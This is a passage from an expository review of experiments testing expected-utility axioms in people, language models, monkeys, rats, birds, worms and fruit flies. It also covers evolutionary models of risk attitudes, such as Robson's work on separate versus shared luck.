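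With the 1992 exponent of 0.88, however, k would be about 4.1 and the theory would predict B. That exponent came from gambles for a few hundred dollars at most, so it may be a poor guide to how people value hundreds of millions. Prospect theory can fit the original Allais pattern, but not with its standard parameters.

### How easily the effects replicate

In *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk* (2020), Ruggeri and colleagues gave Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 questions to 4,098 people in 19 countries, with sums adjusted for inflation and local currency. The results replicated for 94% of the questions, though many effects were smaller than in 1979. The original findings were not peculiar to one country or decade. But repeating the same questions can't show whether the effects appear with other prizes and probabilities.

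In *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox* (2022), Pavlo Blavatskyy, Andreas Ortmann and Valentyn Panchenko compared 81 experiments on the common-consequence effect and called the effect fragile. It was more likely to appear when the prizes were large and hypothetical, when the middle prize was close to the top one, and when experimenters stated the probabilities directly instead of describing the gamble in stages. Some designs reversed it. In their 2023 review of the common-ratio effect, experimental design also made a large difference. According to Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, 78% of the 143 experiments in that review had results consistent with the effect.

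### Can noise create the common-ratio effect?

A person who maximises expected utility but makes random errors can also appear to show the common-ratio effect. Suppose a certain 3,000 has d more expected utility than an 80% chance of 4,000. If we divide both chances by four, a 25% chance of 3,000 has only d/4 more expected utility than a 20% chance of 4,000. If the errors are as large as before, the person will mistakenly choose the chance of 4,000 more often.

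For example, if the probability of choosing the better option is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), a person with d = 1.39 takes the certain 3,000 in 80% of cases. With d/4 = 0.35, the same person takes the 25% chance of 3,000 in 59% of cases. If the errors in the two choices are independent, this person shows the Allais-type combination (safe, then risky) 33% of the time and the opposite combination 12% of the time. An experimenter could easily mistake this for a systematic violation of the independence axiom.

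In *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024) asked 900 people for valuations instead of choices. In one question, people gave the certain sum they considered as good as an 80% chance of 4,000. In the other, they gave the sum that, at a 25% chance, they considered as good as a 20% chance of 4,000. Expected-utility theory implies the same answer to both, whereas a real common-ratio preference implies a lower answer to the first. The study found no systematic difference between the answers. When the same people made ordinary choices, noise could produce a common-ratio effect even in those with no underlying common-ratio preference.

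Echenique and Tserenjigmid reply that the conclusion depends on where the noise enters. The example above adds a random error to the utility of each whole lottery. At any given moment, a person with such errors almost certainly violates independence, and sometimes ranks a lottery above one that is better in every respect. If instead the person's utility for each *prize* fluctuates, they obey the axioms at every moment. Whatever their current utilities are, they prefer the certain 3,000 exactly when they prefer the 25% chance of 3,000, so this kind of noise can't create the effect.

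They also show that valuations can be misleading. Suppose a person's utility for x dollars is √x, and a gamble has the same expected utility as $100 for certain, which is 10. If errors move that expected utility by 1 in either direction, the person values the gamble at 11² = 121 or 9² = 81 dollars, with an average of $101. If the chances of winning the gamble and of receiving the stated amount are both a quarter as large, an error of the same size shifts the utility of the stated amount by 4. The values are then 14² = 196 and 6² = 36, with an average of $116. The averages differ even though the person maximises expected utility. Under more general assumptions about noise, Echenique and Tserenjigmid prove that almost any pattern of valuations is possible.

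Their alternative test is whether the *majority* choice changes. Under the models they examine, noise can move a person from 80% towards 50% but not past it. Kahneman and Tversky's participants went from 80% to 35%, which passes this test. Of the 143 experiments in Blavatskyy and colleagues' review, 41% show the common-ratio effect by this standard and 7% show the reverse. In McGranaghan and colleagues' own choice data, the figures are 10% for each.

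Echenique and Tserenjigmid attribute the lower figure to the choice of prizes and probabilities. Earlier experimenters mostly used values that were likely to produce the effect, and outside that range even a person who follows prospect theory often won't show it. The violation does occur in the classic cases, but its frequency there is a poor guide to its frequency in everyday decisions. Prospect theory may not be the right replacement for expected utility. McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences*, studied both effects across a wide range of parameters and found regularities that none of the leading alternatives explains.

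### Do people stand by their violations?

A violation of independence counts against the reward hypothesis only if it reflects the person's goal. Savage at first chose the Allais pattern. He then wrote out the prizes ticket by ticket, as in the table above, saw that the options differed only on tickets 1–11, and decided that his second choice was an error. But in a 1974 study by Paul Slovic and Tversky, most participants who had violated the axiom kept their choices after reading one argument for it and one against it.

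Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck ran a more careful test in *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022). They described several axioms, including transitivity and independence, as rules in plain language and asked participants which ones they wanted their decisions to follow. A rule that a participant selected could determine which lottery they received. Participants then chose between lotteries. When someone's choices broke a rule they had selected, the researchers pointed out the conflict and let them change the choices, give up the rule or leave both as they were.

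Most participants endorsed the axioms, and far fewer endorsed rules that said the opposite. When people's choices conflicted with an axiom they had endorsed, they more often changed the choices than gave up the axiom. Those who changed their choices seem to have failed to pursue their own goals, and for them Bowling and colleagues' reply that a goal differs from the behaviour it produces is a good one. Some may have made the change to look consistent after an experimenter pointed out the conflict. Those who kept their choices may have goals that no reward function represents, though whether that makes them irrational depends on the money-pump arguments.

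In *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, Bernheim, Lucia, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) looked for mistakes by testing whether people understood their options. They asked 999 people to choose between a certain sum and a chance of $30, or between the same options with each probability of winning divided by five. Participants took the safer option 74% of the time in the original version and about 59% of the time in the scaled-down version. They also filled in a table of the probabilities and prizes for each option, which showed whether they had understood it. The gap between the two versions was 15 percentage points among people who filled in the table correctly and 8 points among those who made errors, so misreading the options doesn't explain the effect.

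But both figures are above one half, so the pooled result would fail Echenique and Tserenjigmid's majority test, and a noisy expected-utility maximiser could have produced it. Bernheim and colleagues say they study the common-ratio effect itself, not whether it refutes expected-utility theory. Their tables also check only whether people understand each option. A person can understand all four options and still not notice that two choices conflict. Nielsen and Rehbeck pointed out such conflicts to their participants.

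### Risk or complexity?

Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, argues that many of these patterns have little to do with risk. He asked people to value sets of 100 boxes. For example, 10 boxes might contain $25 and the other 90 nothing. In the lottery version, the participant gets the contents of one box picked at random. In the "mirror" version, the participant gets the average amount per box, which is $2.50 for certain. Mirrors and lotteries look alike and require similar calculations, but a mirror has only one correct value.

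People valued the lotteries as prospect theory predicts. They overvalued small chances of a gain and undervalued large ones, and did the reverse for losses, which is known as the fourfold pattern. They also disliked gambles that mixed gains with losses. They made similar errors with the mirrors. The fourfold pattern was 97% as strong for mirrors as for lotteries, and loss aversion was about 80% as strong. People who made larger errors with mirrors also deviated more from expected value with lotteries (correlation 0.62). Only 14% of participants showed the pattern for lotteries but not for mirrors. Oprea concludes that much of what looks like a taste for or against risk is a systematic mistake people make when an option is hard to value.

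The fourfold pattern doesn't by itself violate the vNM axioms. If we set u(0) at 0 and u($25) at 1, the sum a person values as much as a 10% chance of $25 has a utility of 0.1, so any set of answers that rises with the chance of winning fits some utility function. That function would have to be oddly shaped and would probably not fit choices with other prizes. Oprea's results therefore challenge probability weighting as an explanation of the Allais paradox more directly than they challenge the paradox itself.

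Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment*, attribute Oprea's results to a confusing experiment. Three quarters of his participants made at least one error on the comprehension questions. Among the rest, the median valuation of the mirrors was correct, while the median valuation of the lotteries followed prospect theory. Uri Simonsohn adds on the blog Data Colada that 21% of the participants gave incoherent answers, such as valuing a 10% chance of $25 above a 90% chance of the same amount, compared with about 3% in earlier experiments.

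Simonsohn also explains how confusion could produce the fourfold pattern. Random answers on a scale from $0 to $25 average $12.50, which is too high for 10% of $25 and too low for 90% of it, just as prospect theory predicts. If a fifth of the participants answer at random and the rest answer correctly, the mean value of the 10% mirror is $4.50, although the median is still $2.50. People who answer at random are likely to do so for both lotteries and mirrors, which would also create a correlation between the two.

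In *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, Oprea says the comprehension questions were meant to train participants, whose error rate fell sharply as they went along. Among those who made no errors, the mean valuations of the mirrors still showed the fourfold pattern and loss aversion, and the correlation with lotteries remained. He considers the median unrepresentative because about three quarters of the deviations from the correct value were in the direction prospect theory predicts. In *"Complexity" 2*, Simonsohn (2025) defends the use of medians.

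The direction of the errors is weaker evidence than Oprea suggests. On a scale from $0 to $25, about nine in ten random answers would be above $2.50, so they would mostly err in the same direction. Oprea's data do establish that a method widely used to measure risk preferences can produce the same pattern when there is no risk.

Bernheim and colleagues tested the common-ratio effect in this way. In their riskless tasks, every ticket in a bag paid the same amount, which participants had to work out from a formula. The table gives the difference, in percentage points, between how often people chose the "safer" option in the original and scaled-down versions.

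| Condition | With risk | Without risk |
|---|---|---|
| Participants described the options after making all their choices | 17 | 14 |
| Participants described the options just before each choice | 15 | 6 |
| A notice reminded participants that the riskless tasks involved no risk | 14 | 8 |

When participants only described the options afterwards, the effect was nearly as large without risk as with it, which is what Oprea would expect. When they had to think about each option first, or saw a reminder, the effect shrank in the riskless tasks but hardly changed in the risky ones. Much of the effect that remained in the riskless tasks came from people who still thought those tasks involved risk. Their gap was 23 points, compared with 4 points among the rest. In a later experiment, participants who made no comprehension errors showed a gap of 16 points with risk and none without it.

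These results favour Banki and colleagues' explanation over Oprea's, at least for the common-ratio effect, but they don't show that people's risky choices are free of mistakes. In the riskless tasks, where the right answer was known, about a quarter of the wrong choices came from people who had described the options correctly, so this check presumably missed some mistakes in the risky tasks too.

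### Axiom tests on language models

Researchers have given language models similar tests. *STEER* (2024), an early benchmark by Raman, Amouyal and colleagues, gave 14 models multiple-choice questions about rational decisions. The models with fewer than 40 billion parameters did not reliably beat random guessing. However, a model might identify the rational answer to such questions without choosing consistently itself. *Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, tested consistency by repeatedly asking models which of two described outcomes they preferred. Larger models had fewer cycles in their preferences, and in the largest the estimated probability of a cycle was below 1%. In larger models, the utility of a lottery, estimated from the model's choices, was also closer to the average utility of its outcomes. These results suggest that models came closer to expected-utility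 theory as they became more capable.

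## Whether animals' choices break the axioms

Experimenters can't describe a lottery to a monkey or a bird, so the animal has to learn what each option yields by choosing it many times. This gives the experimenter thousands of choices from one individual, whereas most people in tests of the Allais paradox answer each question once. Animals, like Tversky's students, don't always make the same choice when offered the same options, so researchers usually say that an animal prefers A to B if it chooses A significantly more than half the time.

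### Juice lotteries and the continuity axiom

Wolfram Schultz's laboratory at the University of Cambridge tests rhesus monkeys with lotteries whose outcomes are amounts of fruit juice. Each lottery appears on a screen as one or more horizontal bars. The height of a bar shows an amount of juice, and its length shows the probability of getting that amount. The monkey picks a lottery by moving a joystick, and receives one of its outcomes about a second later. Each monkey practises for more than 10,000 trials before the tests begin.

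In *Nonhuman Primates Satisfy Utility Maximization in Compliance with the Continuity Axiom* (2021), Ferrari-Toniolo, Bujold and colleagues tested four monkeys, two with this display and two with a similar one on a touch screen. They tested transitivity first, and in all 141 sets of three amounts, the monkeys' majority choices formed a consistent ranking. The study could hardly test completeness. The monkeys occasionally refused to choose between two poor options, and the researchers left such pairs out of later tests.

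The test of continuity used three rewards, such as 0.5 ml, 0.25 ml and nothing, and offered monkeys a choice between the middle one and a lottery over the other two. When the chance of 0.5 ml was low, the monkeys took the certain 0.25 ml. As the chance rose, they gradually switched to the lottery, so at some probability they were indifferent. As expected, this probability was higher when the middle reward was larger and lower when the top reward was larger. In one monkey, raising the top reward in steps of 0.01 ml produced no sudden jumps. Two of the monkeys also passed the test when the middle option was itself a lottery, and when all three options were lotteries.

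The results rule out one kind of lexicographic choice, in which a monkey compares options by their largest possible reward and uses probability only to break ties. Such a monkey would take any chance of 0.5 ml over a certain 0.25 ml. However, no experiment can strictly refute continuity, because a monkey that refuses a lottery at a probability of 0.999 might accept it at 0.9999. The rewards were also all small drinks, so the experiment did not test continuity for outcomes like death, where people doubt it.

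In all four monkeys, the probability at which they were indifferent was 2 to 10 percentage points lower in the second half of a session than in the first. Ferrari-Toniolo and colleagues suggest this was partly because of how much the monkeys had drunk.

### Independence in 36 option sets

Ferrari-Toniolo, Seak and Schultz (2022), in *Risky choice*, tested the independence axiom in three monkeys. Option A was always 0.25 ml for certain. In half of the tests, they adapted the common-consequence design of the Allais paradox, as in this example:

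| Option | Nothing | 0.25 ml | 0.5 ml |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| B | 10% | 70% | 20% |
| C | 70% | 30% | 0% |
| D | 80% | 0% | 20% |

Taking a 70% chance of 0.25 ml of juice away from both A and B turns them into C and D, so a monkey that obeys independence and prefers A to B must also prefer C to D. The other half of the tests were common-ratio tests, which multiply every chance of juice by the same number. Each monkey faced 18 tests of each kind, with probabilities spread over the whole range.

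Outright reversals, in which a monkey significantly preferred the safer option in one pair and the riskier option in the other, occurred in only 9 of the 108 tests (8%). Eight came from a single monkey, and all eight went in the opposite direction to Allais's, with the monkey preferring B to A but C to D. Another monkey showed no reversals.

The researchers also looked for smaller changes. Their measure, S, equals half the difference between how often the monkey chose A over B and how often it chose C over D. S differed significantly from zero in 50 of the 108 tests (46%), while chance alone would produce about five. In 41 of the 50, the monkey chose the safer option more often in the second pair, again the reverse of Allais's pattern. Some changes were large, such as a rise of about 51 percentage points in the share of choices for the safer option in one common-consequence test.

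In a common-ratio test, how often an animal chooses each option can change by degrees without breaking the independence axiom. As in the human experiments, reducing all the reward probabilities by the same factor brings the two options closer in expected utility, so random errors push choices towards 50%, but not past it. A common-consequence test takes the same amount of expected utility from both options, so the difference between them stays the same and such errors don't change how often each is chosen.

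The significant changes in 22 of the 54 common-consequence tests are therefore better evidence against independence than those in 28 of the 54 common-ratio tests. But this depends on the kind of noise. The monkeys may make more errors with B than with D if B's three possible outcomes make it harder to read. Ferrari-Toniolo and colleagues acknowledge that other kinds of noise might explain violations without probability weighting.

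### Fitting the monkeys' choices

The researchers fitted three models to the choices and compared them by a score that penalises extra parameters. Lower scores are better.

| Model | Monkey A | Monkey B | Monkey C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected amount of juice | 204.4 | 144.8 | 216.8 |
| Expected utility | 149.5 | 118.7 | 115.6 |
| Utility with probability weighting | 140.5 | 114.4 | 110.4 |

The model with probability weighting, taken from prospect theory, best fitted the choices of all three monkeys. But most of the improvement came from replacing amounts of juice with utilities, and weighting the probabilities added much less. On new lotteries, weighting improved the predictions for two monkeys but not for Monkey B.

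Expected-utility theory predicts no changes in choice in the common-consequence tests, so it can't explain the ones that occurred. The weighting model accounts for some of the pattern but far from all of it, since the correlation between its predicted changes and the actual ones ranged from 0.21 to 0.46.

The monkeys also weighted probabilities differently from the people in Tversky and Kahneman's experiments. The table gives the weights calculated from the fitted formulas.

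| Probability | Monkey A | Monkey B | Monkey C | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.71 |

People treat a 90% chance as much worse than certainty, while the monkeys hardly distinguished the two. This explains why the monkeys tended to reverse Allais's pattern. In the example above, choosing A over B raises the chance of getting any juice from 90% to 100%, and choosing C over D raises it from 20% to 30%. For people, the first increase adds 0.29 to the weight and the second adds only 0.06, so the safer option is more attractive in the first pair. For Monkey A, the first increase adds less than 0.01 and the second adds 0.19, so the safer option is more attractive in the second pair.

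These weights may not be a fixed trait of the animals. In earlier experiments, the same laboratory found that the weights had the same shape as in humans when probabilities varied unpredictably from trial to trial, and the opposite shape when trials came in blocks.

### Monkeys and people compared

Ferrari-Toniolo and colleagues used the monkeys' results to predict the direction of the effect in 39 human common-consequence experiments. Their predictions were right in 82% of cases, but always guessing the more common direction would have been right in 67%. Few of the human experiments used the same probabilities as the monkey tests, so the predictions relied on extrapolation.

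Seak, Ferrari-Toniolo and colleagues (2023) made a more direct comparison in *Systematic comparison of risky choices in humans and monkeys*. They gave similar lotteries to 126 people and two monkeys. The people could win $0, $10 or $20, and the monkeys could win 0, 0.25 or 0.5 ml of water. Each person faced each choice once, while the two monkeys together made more than 42,000 choices.

Overall, the two species chose alike. A simple model fitted to the people's choices predicted how often each monkey would take the safer option, with correlations of 0.81 and 0.83. But this is a weak test of similarity. The model's inputs were the chances of the best and worst outcomes and the factor by which both options had been scaled down, so any two choosers who prefer better odds would produce a fairly high correlation.

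The monkeys' and people's violations of independence did not match. A model fitted to the people's violations failed to predict the monkeys' (correlation 0.08). Both monkeys had significant violations in each direction, but in different places, while the people's average choices showed none. The violations clustered near the points of indifference, where choices are most variable. Seak and colleagues attribute the difference between species to utility, since the people were more averse to risk, and suggest that monkeys and people share a mechanism for weighting probabilities. Their evidence is that one parameter of the weighting function did not differ significantly between the species, which does not establish that it is the same.

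### What a few trained monkeys can show

Researchers can use thousands of choices from one monkey to show that its behaviour doesn't fit a given utility model, without averaging over animals with different tastes. The Cambridge researchers mixed the option sets at random within each session, so a monkey's gradual loss of thirst should have affected both pairs in a test about equally.

Three monkeys are too few to estimate how common violations are among rhesus monkeys, especially since one of them produced eight of the nine reversals. Both monkeys in the 2023 comparison had also taken part in the 2022 experiment, so it was not an independent replication.

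Training also makes the results harder to generalise. Ferrari-Toniolo and colleagues suggest that their monkeys rarely reversed their preferences because they knew the lotteries well. If so, their choices may be more like an expert gambler's than those of a monkey meeting an uncertain food source for the first time. Tiny rewards and hundreds of trials a day might also encourage risk-taking, because a monkey that loses can soon try again. Xu and Kralik (2014), in *Risky business*, tested this explanation with larger rewards of solid food and fewer trials per session. Their rhesus monkeys still preferred the risky option unless the safe one gave more food on average. The preference for risk therefore isn't just a product of the juice task, but we can't tell from this whether violations of independence would persist too.

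In larger groups, an average can hide what individuals do. D'Onofrio, Gastaldi and Addessi (2025), in *Factors Modulating the Occurrence of the Selective-Value Effect in Tufted Capuchin Monkeys*, offered twelve capuchins a choice between a favourite food alone and the same food with a less popular one added. As a group, they preferred the larger meal in every condition. But when they liked the extra food much less and the next trial came after 10 seconds, eight of the twelve showed no significant preference. With a 30-second wait, the number fell to five. It may have been sensible for the capuchins to care little about the extra food if eating it delayed their next chance at the favourite.

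### Rats

Raymond Battalio, John Kagel and Don MacDonald tested independence in animals decades before the Cambridge group. In 1985 they reported Allais-type violations in rats that chose between uncertain amounts of food. Their 1990 paper, *Tests of 'fanning out' of indifference curves*, extended the work to losses and added parallel experiments in which people faced real losses. In common-ratio tests, both species violated independence in the direction Allais described.

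They also tested a leading explanation of the Allais paradox, Mark Machina's "fanning out" hypothesis, which holds that choosers become more averse to risk as the lotteries on offer improve. Both rats and people systematically violated the hypothesis over part of the range of probabilities. *Animals' Choices Over Uncertain Outcomes* (MacDonald, Kagel and Battalio, 1991) reports further experiments in which rats again showed clear Allais-type violations in common-ratio tests.

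The rats also broke betweenness, a weaker condition that independence implies. Under betweenness, a chooser who prefers A to B ranks any mixture of the two below A and above B. Some rival theories assume betweenness but not independence, and MacDonald and colleagues' results count against those theories as well.

The rats' violations were in the same direction as those in most human experiments, while the Cambridge monkeys' were mostly in the opposite direction. The experiments differed in too many respects to attribute this to species. Critics of the rat experiments have suggested that the animals had not fully learned the odds. The objection about noise also applies to common-ratio tests on rats, unless the rats' majority choice changes.

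### Hungry birds

Experiments on foraging animals often test whether an extra option changes the choice between two others. If each option has a fixed value, adding a poor third option, or decoy, should not affect which of the original two an animal prefers. Decoys often change people's preferences, and biologists have reported similar effects in birds. Some have concluded that animals value options by comparing them with whatever else is available.

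Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik (2004), in *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice*, offer the strongest reply. Unlike a person, who can read about a decoy, a bird has to learn about it by eating from it. The decoy may then change how hungry the bird is, and a hungrier bird can reasonably make a different choice, just as a diner can reasonably prefer lamb to ice cream before dinner and ice cream to lamb after it.

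They tested this explanation on starlings. One main option gave a large meal after a long delay, and the other gave a smaller meal after a short delay. Two decoys each gave half as much food per second of delay as the main options. One decoy gave a larger meal after a longer delay than the other, so birds that trained with that decoy ate more overall.

| What differed between treatments | Did preference between the main options change? |
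|---|---|
| Extra food only, with no decoys | Yes (p < 0.008) |
| The decoy, with its effect on food intake | Apparently (p = 0.06) |
| The decoy, with extra food to equalise intake | No (p = 0.68) |

The birds chose the large meal more often when they had eaten less. Within the same treatment, where intake was equal, their choices with and without the decoy did not detectably differ.

Each decoy group had only six birds, so the experiment could have missed a small effect of comparison. The result without decoys is firmer, because food intake alone was enough to change preferences. The explanation is also better than most attempts to rescue a theory by redescribing its outcomes, because it can be tested. If the birds are choosing between "a meal when hungry" and "a meal when less hungry", the violation should disappear when they are equally hungry, as it did.

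Schuck-Paim and colleagues apply the idea to two earlier experiments. In one, some grey jays chose 25 times between one raisin and three, while others chose 25 times between two single raisins. The jays then chose between one raisin a short way into a tube and three raisins deeper inside, where the risk presumably seemed greater. Those that had seen only single raisins were more willing to go deep for three. The original researcher thought the earlier options had distorted the jays' judgement. But the jays offered only single raisins had collected about 25 each, compared with about 62 in the other group, so they may have had more to gain from the larger prize.

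In the other experiment, hummingbirds chose between artificial flowers that differed in the volume and sugar concentration of their nectar. Adding a third, poorer flower made the birds favour the most profitable one more strongly. The birds made about a fifth of their visits to the poor flower, which may have lowered their energy intake and made the best flower more valuable to them. Without measurements of the birds' energy reserves, this remains a possible explanation for both experiments. Changing needs could also explain the cyclic choices between artificial flowers that Sharoni Shafir reported in honeybees in 1994. Those cycles count against transitivity only if the bees' needs were the same for every pair of flowers.

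Schuck-Paim and colleagues do not claim that hunger explains every inconsistency in animal choice.

### A cycle in worms

Hunger can't easily explain a cycle found in the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, because all the worms tested had gone without food for about the same time. In *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects*, Iwanir, Ruach and colleagues (2019) placed 100 to 200 genetically identical worms in the middle of a dish, with a different attractive chemical on each side, and counted how many went to each chemical.

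In more than 85% of the 378 pairs of options, the worms preferred the option that was more attractive when tested alone. Among the 243 sets of three different chemicals that the researchers could classify with confidence, only 3% formed a full cycle. One cycle appeared reliably in repeated experiments. At certain doses, the worms preferred trimethylthiazole to isoamyl alcohol, isoamyl alcohol to diacetyl, and diacetyl to trimethylthiazole.

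Worms with different but individually consistent rankings could also produce a cycle as a group, so the researchers retested the minority that had chosen trimethylthiazole over diacetyl. Most of these worms now chose diacetyl, so they were not a subgroup that consistently preferred trimethylthiazole.

The worms also showed a decoy effect. They preferred isoamyl alcohol to diacetyl by about two to one. When the researchers added trimethylthiazole as a third option, only about 10% of the worms chose it, but the rest now preferred diacetyl by about two to one.

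A pair of sensory neurons called AWA accounts for much of this behaviour. A moderate background of diacetyl turned the worms' attraction to trimethylthiazole into repulsion, while a background of trimethylthiazole left their attraction to diacetyl unchanged. In mutant worms without the diacetyl receptor on AWA, background diacetyl did not cause this reversal.

The researchers defined each option in advance by its chemical and dose, and no fixed ranking of those options fits the worms' choices. The choices could still be consistent with transitivity if trimethylthiazole smells different when diacetyl is in the air, because the worms would then never have faced the same option twice. This is plausible, since the two chemicals mix in the dish and interact in the worm's nose. But it requires giving each chemical a value that depends on which others are nearby.

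### Transitive mate choice in fruit flies

Arbuthnott, Fedina and colleagues (2017), in *Mate choice in fruit flies is rational and adaptive*, offered male fruit flies a choice between females from two of ten inbred lines. Females of the same line are genetically identical, so the researchers could offer the same option to many males. They tested all 45 pairs of lines and reported that preferences were transitive in 95% of the sets of three lines. If a coin toss had decided each pair, the expected figure would be 75%. Males of a second strain gave a similar ranking, as did males that couldn't see the females or couldn't detect some of their chemical signals.

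Each male chose only once, so the experiment shows that the group's choices were transitive, not that any individual's were. Arbuthnott and colleagues argue that the agreement between strains makes individual transitivity likely. The females also influenced the results, because some lines accepted males more quickly. When the researchers corrected for this, the ranking remained largely transitive.

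The evidence that the males benefited is weaker. Their preferences matched the number of offspring each line produced only after the researchers excluded one line that was very fertile but unpopular. After the correction for female receptivity, the correlation between male preference and number of offspring was almost zero (0.004). Males may therefore rank mates consistently without ranking them by reproductive success.

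## Whether natural selection favours expected utility

Expected-utility theory would have an evolutionary basis if animals that followed it left more descendants than animals that did not. The simulations by Singh and colleagues can't test this, since all of their agents already maximised reward. Robson (1996), in *A biological basis for expected and non-expected utility*, compared creatures with different attitudes to risk and found that the answer depends on whether each creature's luck is independent or shared by all of them.

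### Separate and shared luck

In the simplest version of Robson's model, individuals reproduce asexually, live for one generation and pass their type to all their offspring. A type is a disposition to choose a particular gamble. The outcome of the gamble is an amount x of food or other resources, and ψ(x) is the expected number of offspring of an individual that gets x.

Suppose first that luck is separate, as when one animal meets a predator and its neighbour doesn't.

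1. In a large population good and bad luck even out, so each generation a type multiplies by its average number of offspring, Σ q(x)ψ(x), where q(x) is the probability of getting x.
2. The type with the highest average grows fastest and eventually makes up almost the whole population.
3. The surviving creatures therefore choose as though they maximised the average of ψ. This makes ψ their utility function, and their choices satisfy the vNM axioms.

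Such creatures are risk-averse about food if each extra unit adds fewer offspring than the last, but they are risk-neutral about the number of offspring.

When luck is shared, as when a harsh winter hits every member of the type, long-run growth depends on the geometric mean of offspring number. A gamble that gives 4 offspring or 1 at even odds multiplies the type by 4 × 1 = 4 over one good generation and one bad one, which is a factor of 2 per generation. A safe option worth 2.2 offspring therefore beats the gamble, although it would lose if each member's luck were separate, because the gamble would then average 2.5 offspring.

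| Type | Growth per generation | Descendants per founder after ten generations |
|---|---|---|
| 4 or 1, separate luck | 2.5 | 9,537 |
| 2.2 for certain | 2.2 | 2,656 |
| 4 or 1, shared luck | 2 | 1,024 in a typical run |

The *average* size of the shared-luck type after ten generations is also 9,537, but the luckiest 17% of runs account for 88% of that average. The chance that this type outnumbers the safe one is about 38% after ten generations, 10% after a hundred, and less than one in 100,000 after a thousand.

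Robson (2001), in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*, gives the formula for a mixture of the two kinds of luck. If environment s occurs with probability π(s), a type's long-run growth rate is

Σ π(s) ln[Σ q(x|s)ψ(x)].

The inner sum averages over separate luck within an environment. The logarithm then penalises differences between environments.

This formula can favour a gamble that gives an individual fewer offspring whether it wins or loses. A gamble of 3.9 or 0.9 offspring with separate luck for each individual grows its type by a factor of 2.4 per generation, so it beats a gamble of 4 or 1 with shared luck, which grows its type by a factor of 2. No utility function that rises with an individual's own number of offspring can produce the choice that selection favours here.

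### When it pays to toss a coin

Shared luck can also favour random choice. In an example that Robson takes from William Cooper and Robert Kaplan, animals that turn white in autumn survive snowy winters and die in clear ones, while animals that stay dark do the reverse. If half of all winters are snowy, both types eventually die out. A type whose members each turn white with probability 1/2 loses half its members every winter but never all of them. Like Machina's mother with her coin toss, this type does better by mixing two equally good options than by choosing either one, which violates the independence axiom.

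Brennan and Lo (2012), in *An Evolutionary Model of Bounded Rationality and Intelligence*, simulated a similar case. Nests in a valley produce three offspring each in sunny weather and none in rain, while nests on a plateau produce three each in rain and none in sunny weather. The weather is sunny 75% of the time. A type that always chose the valley grew from 10 members to almost 16 million in thirteen generations, and the first rain then wiped it out. A type that chose the valley 75% of the time had about 174 million members after 25 generations. If the weather varied independently for each nest, always choosing the valley would be best.

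Variety can help even when extinction is not a threat. According to *Evolutionary Foundation for Heterogeneity in Risk Aversion* (2021), individuals in the fastest-growing population differ in their aversion to shared risk, but all are neutral about separate risk. In the earlier example, suppose 11 in every 36 members of a type take the shared gamble of 4 or 1, and the rest take the safe 2.2. The type then averages 2.75 offspring in good generations and 1.83 in bad ones, so it grows by √(2.75 × 1.83), or about 2.245, per generation, compared with 2.2 if all its members played safe.

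### Fitness as utility

Okasha (2011), in *Optimal Choice in the Face of Risk*, compares utility, which a rational agent maximises, with fitness, which natural selection tends to increase. An animal may benefit from a steady food supply because each extra unit of food adds fewer offspring than the last, or because variation in the number of offspring itself slows the growth of the animal's type. Allais similarly distinguished valuing each extra unit of money less from disliking risk itself. Okasha concludes that evolution has more in common with theories that drop the independence axiom than with expected-utility theory.

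Whether natural selection favours expected utility depends on what we count as utility. The theory holds if each individual's luck is separate, in which case utility can be the number of offspring. It also holds if all luck is shared, but utility can then be the logarithm of that number. It fails only when both kinds of luck are present and utility depends solely on an individual's own offspring.

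Philip Curry showed in 2001 how to rescue the theory by letting utility depend on an individual's offspring relative to the population average. In the population where 11 in 36 gamble, the figures are:

| | Good generation | Bad generation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population average | 2.75 | 1.83 | |
| Gambler's offspring | 4 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Gambler's offspring, relative to the population | 1.45 | 0.55 | 1 |
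| Safe individual's offspring | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Safe individual's offspring, relative to the population | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1 |

Gambling looks better in absolute numbers, but the two options are equally good in relative terms. An expected-utility maximiser with this relative utility would be indifferent between them, as the best mixture requires.

This is another case of redescribing outcomes to save the axioms, though here evolutionary theory determines the new description. Okasha doubts that animals could follow the rule in practice, because they would have to keep track of how many offspring everyone else has, which is probably impossible for most species. An animal that cares about its own offspring, or about food and sex, may be the best that evolution can produce. Okasha therefore finds it plausible that evolved creatures violate expected-utility theory, but leaves open whether this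 explains the particular violations experimenters have found.

Robson's model predicts that people will obey the axioms when each person's risk is separate, but people violate them in tests of the Allais paradox, where the lotteries are usually separate. To explain these violations, we would have to suppose that habits suited to shared risks also govern choices about separate ones. Robson described Allais-type choices in rats as a puzzle that no one seemed to have addressed from an evolutionary point of view.

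### Evolved probability weighting

The biologist John McNamara found another way to describe the choices that selection favours, which changes the probabilities instead of the outcomes. We divide the probability of each environment by the population's average number of offspring in it, then rescale the results to add up to 1. In the example, good and bad generations then count as 40% and 60% likely instead of 50% each. The gamble is worth 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.2 offspring, the same as the safe option.

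Price and Jones (2020), in *Fitness-maximizers employ pessimistic probability weighting for decisions under risk*, argue that such pessimism in decision-making evolved. They begin with herders in northern Kenya, for whom one disastrous year can undo any number of good ones. Goat herds grow three times as fast as camel herds, but a household that keeps only goats has a 0.4% chance of lasting in the long term, compared with nearly 70% for a household with a mixed herd made up mostly of camels.

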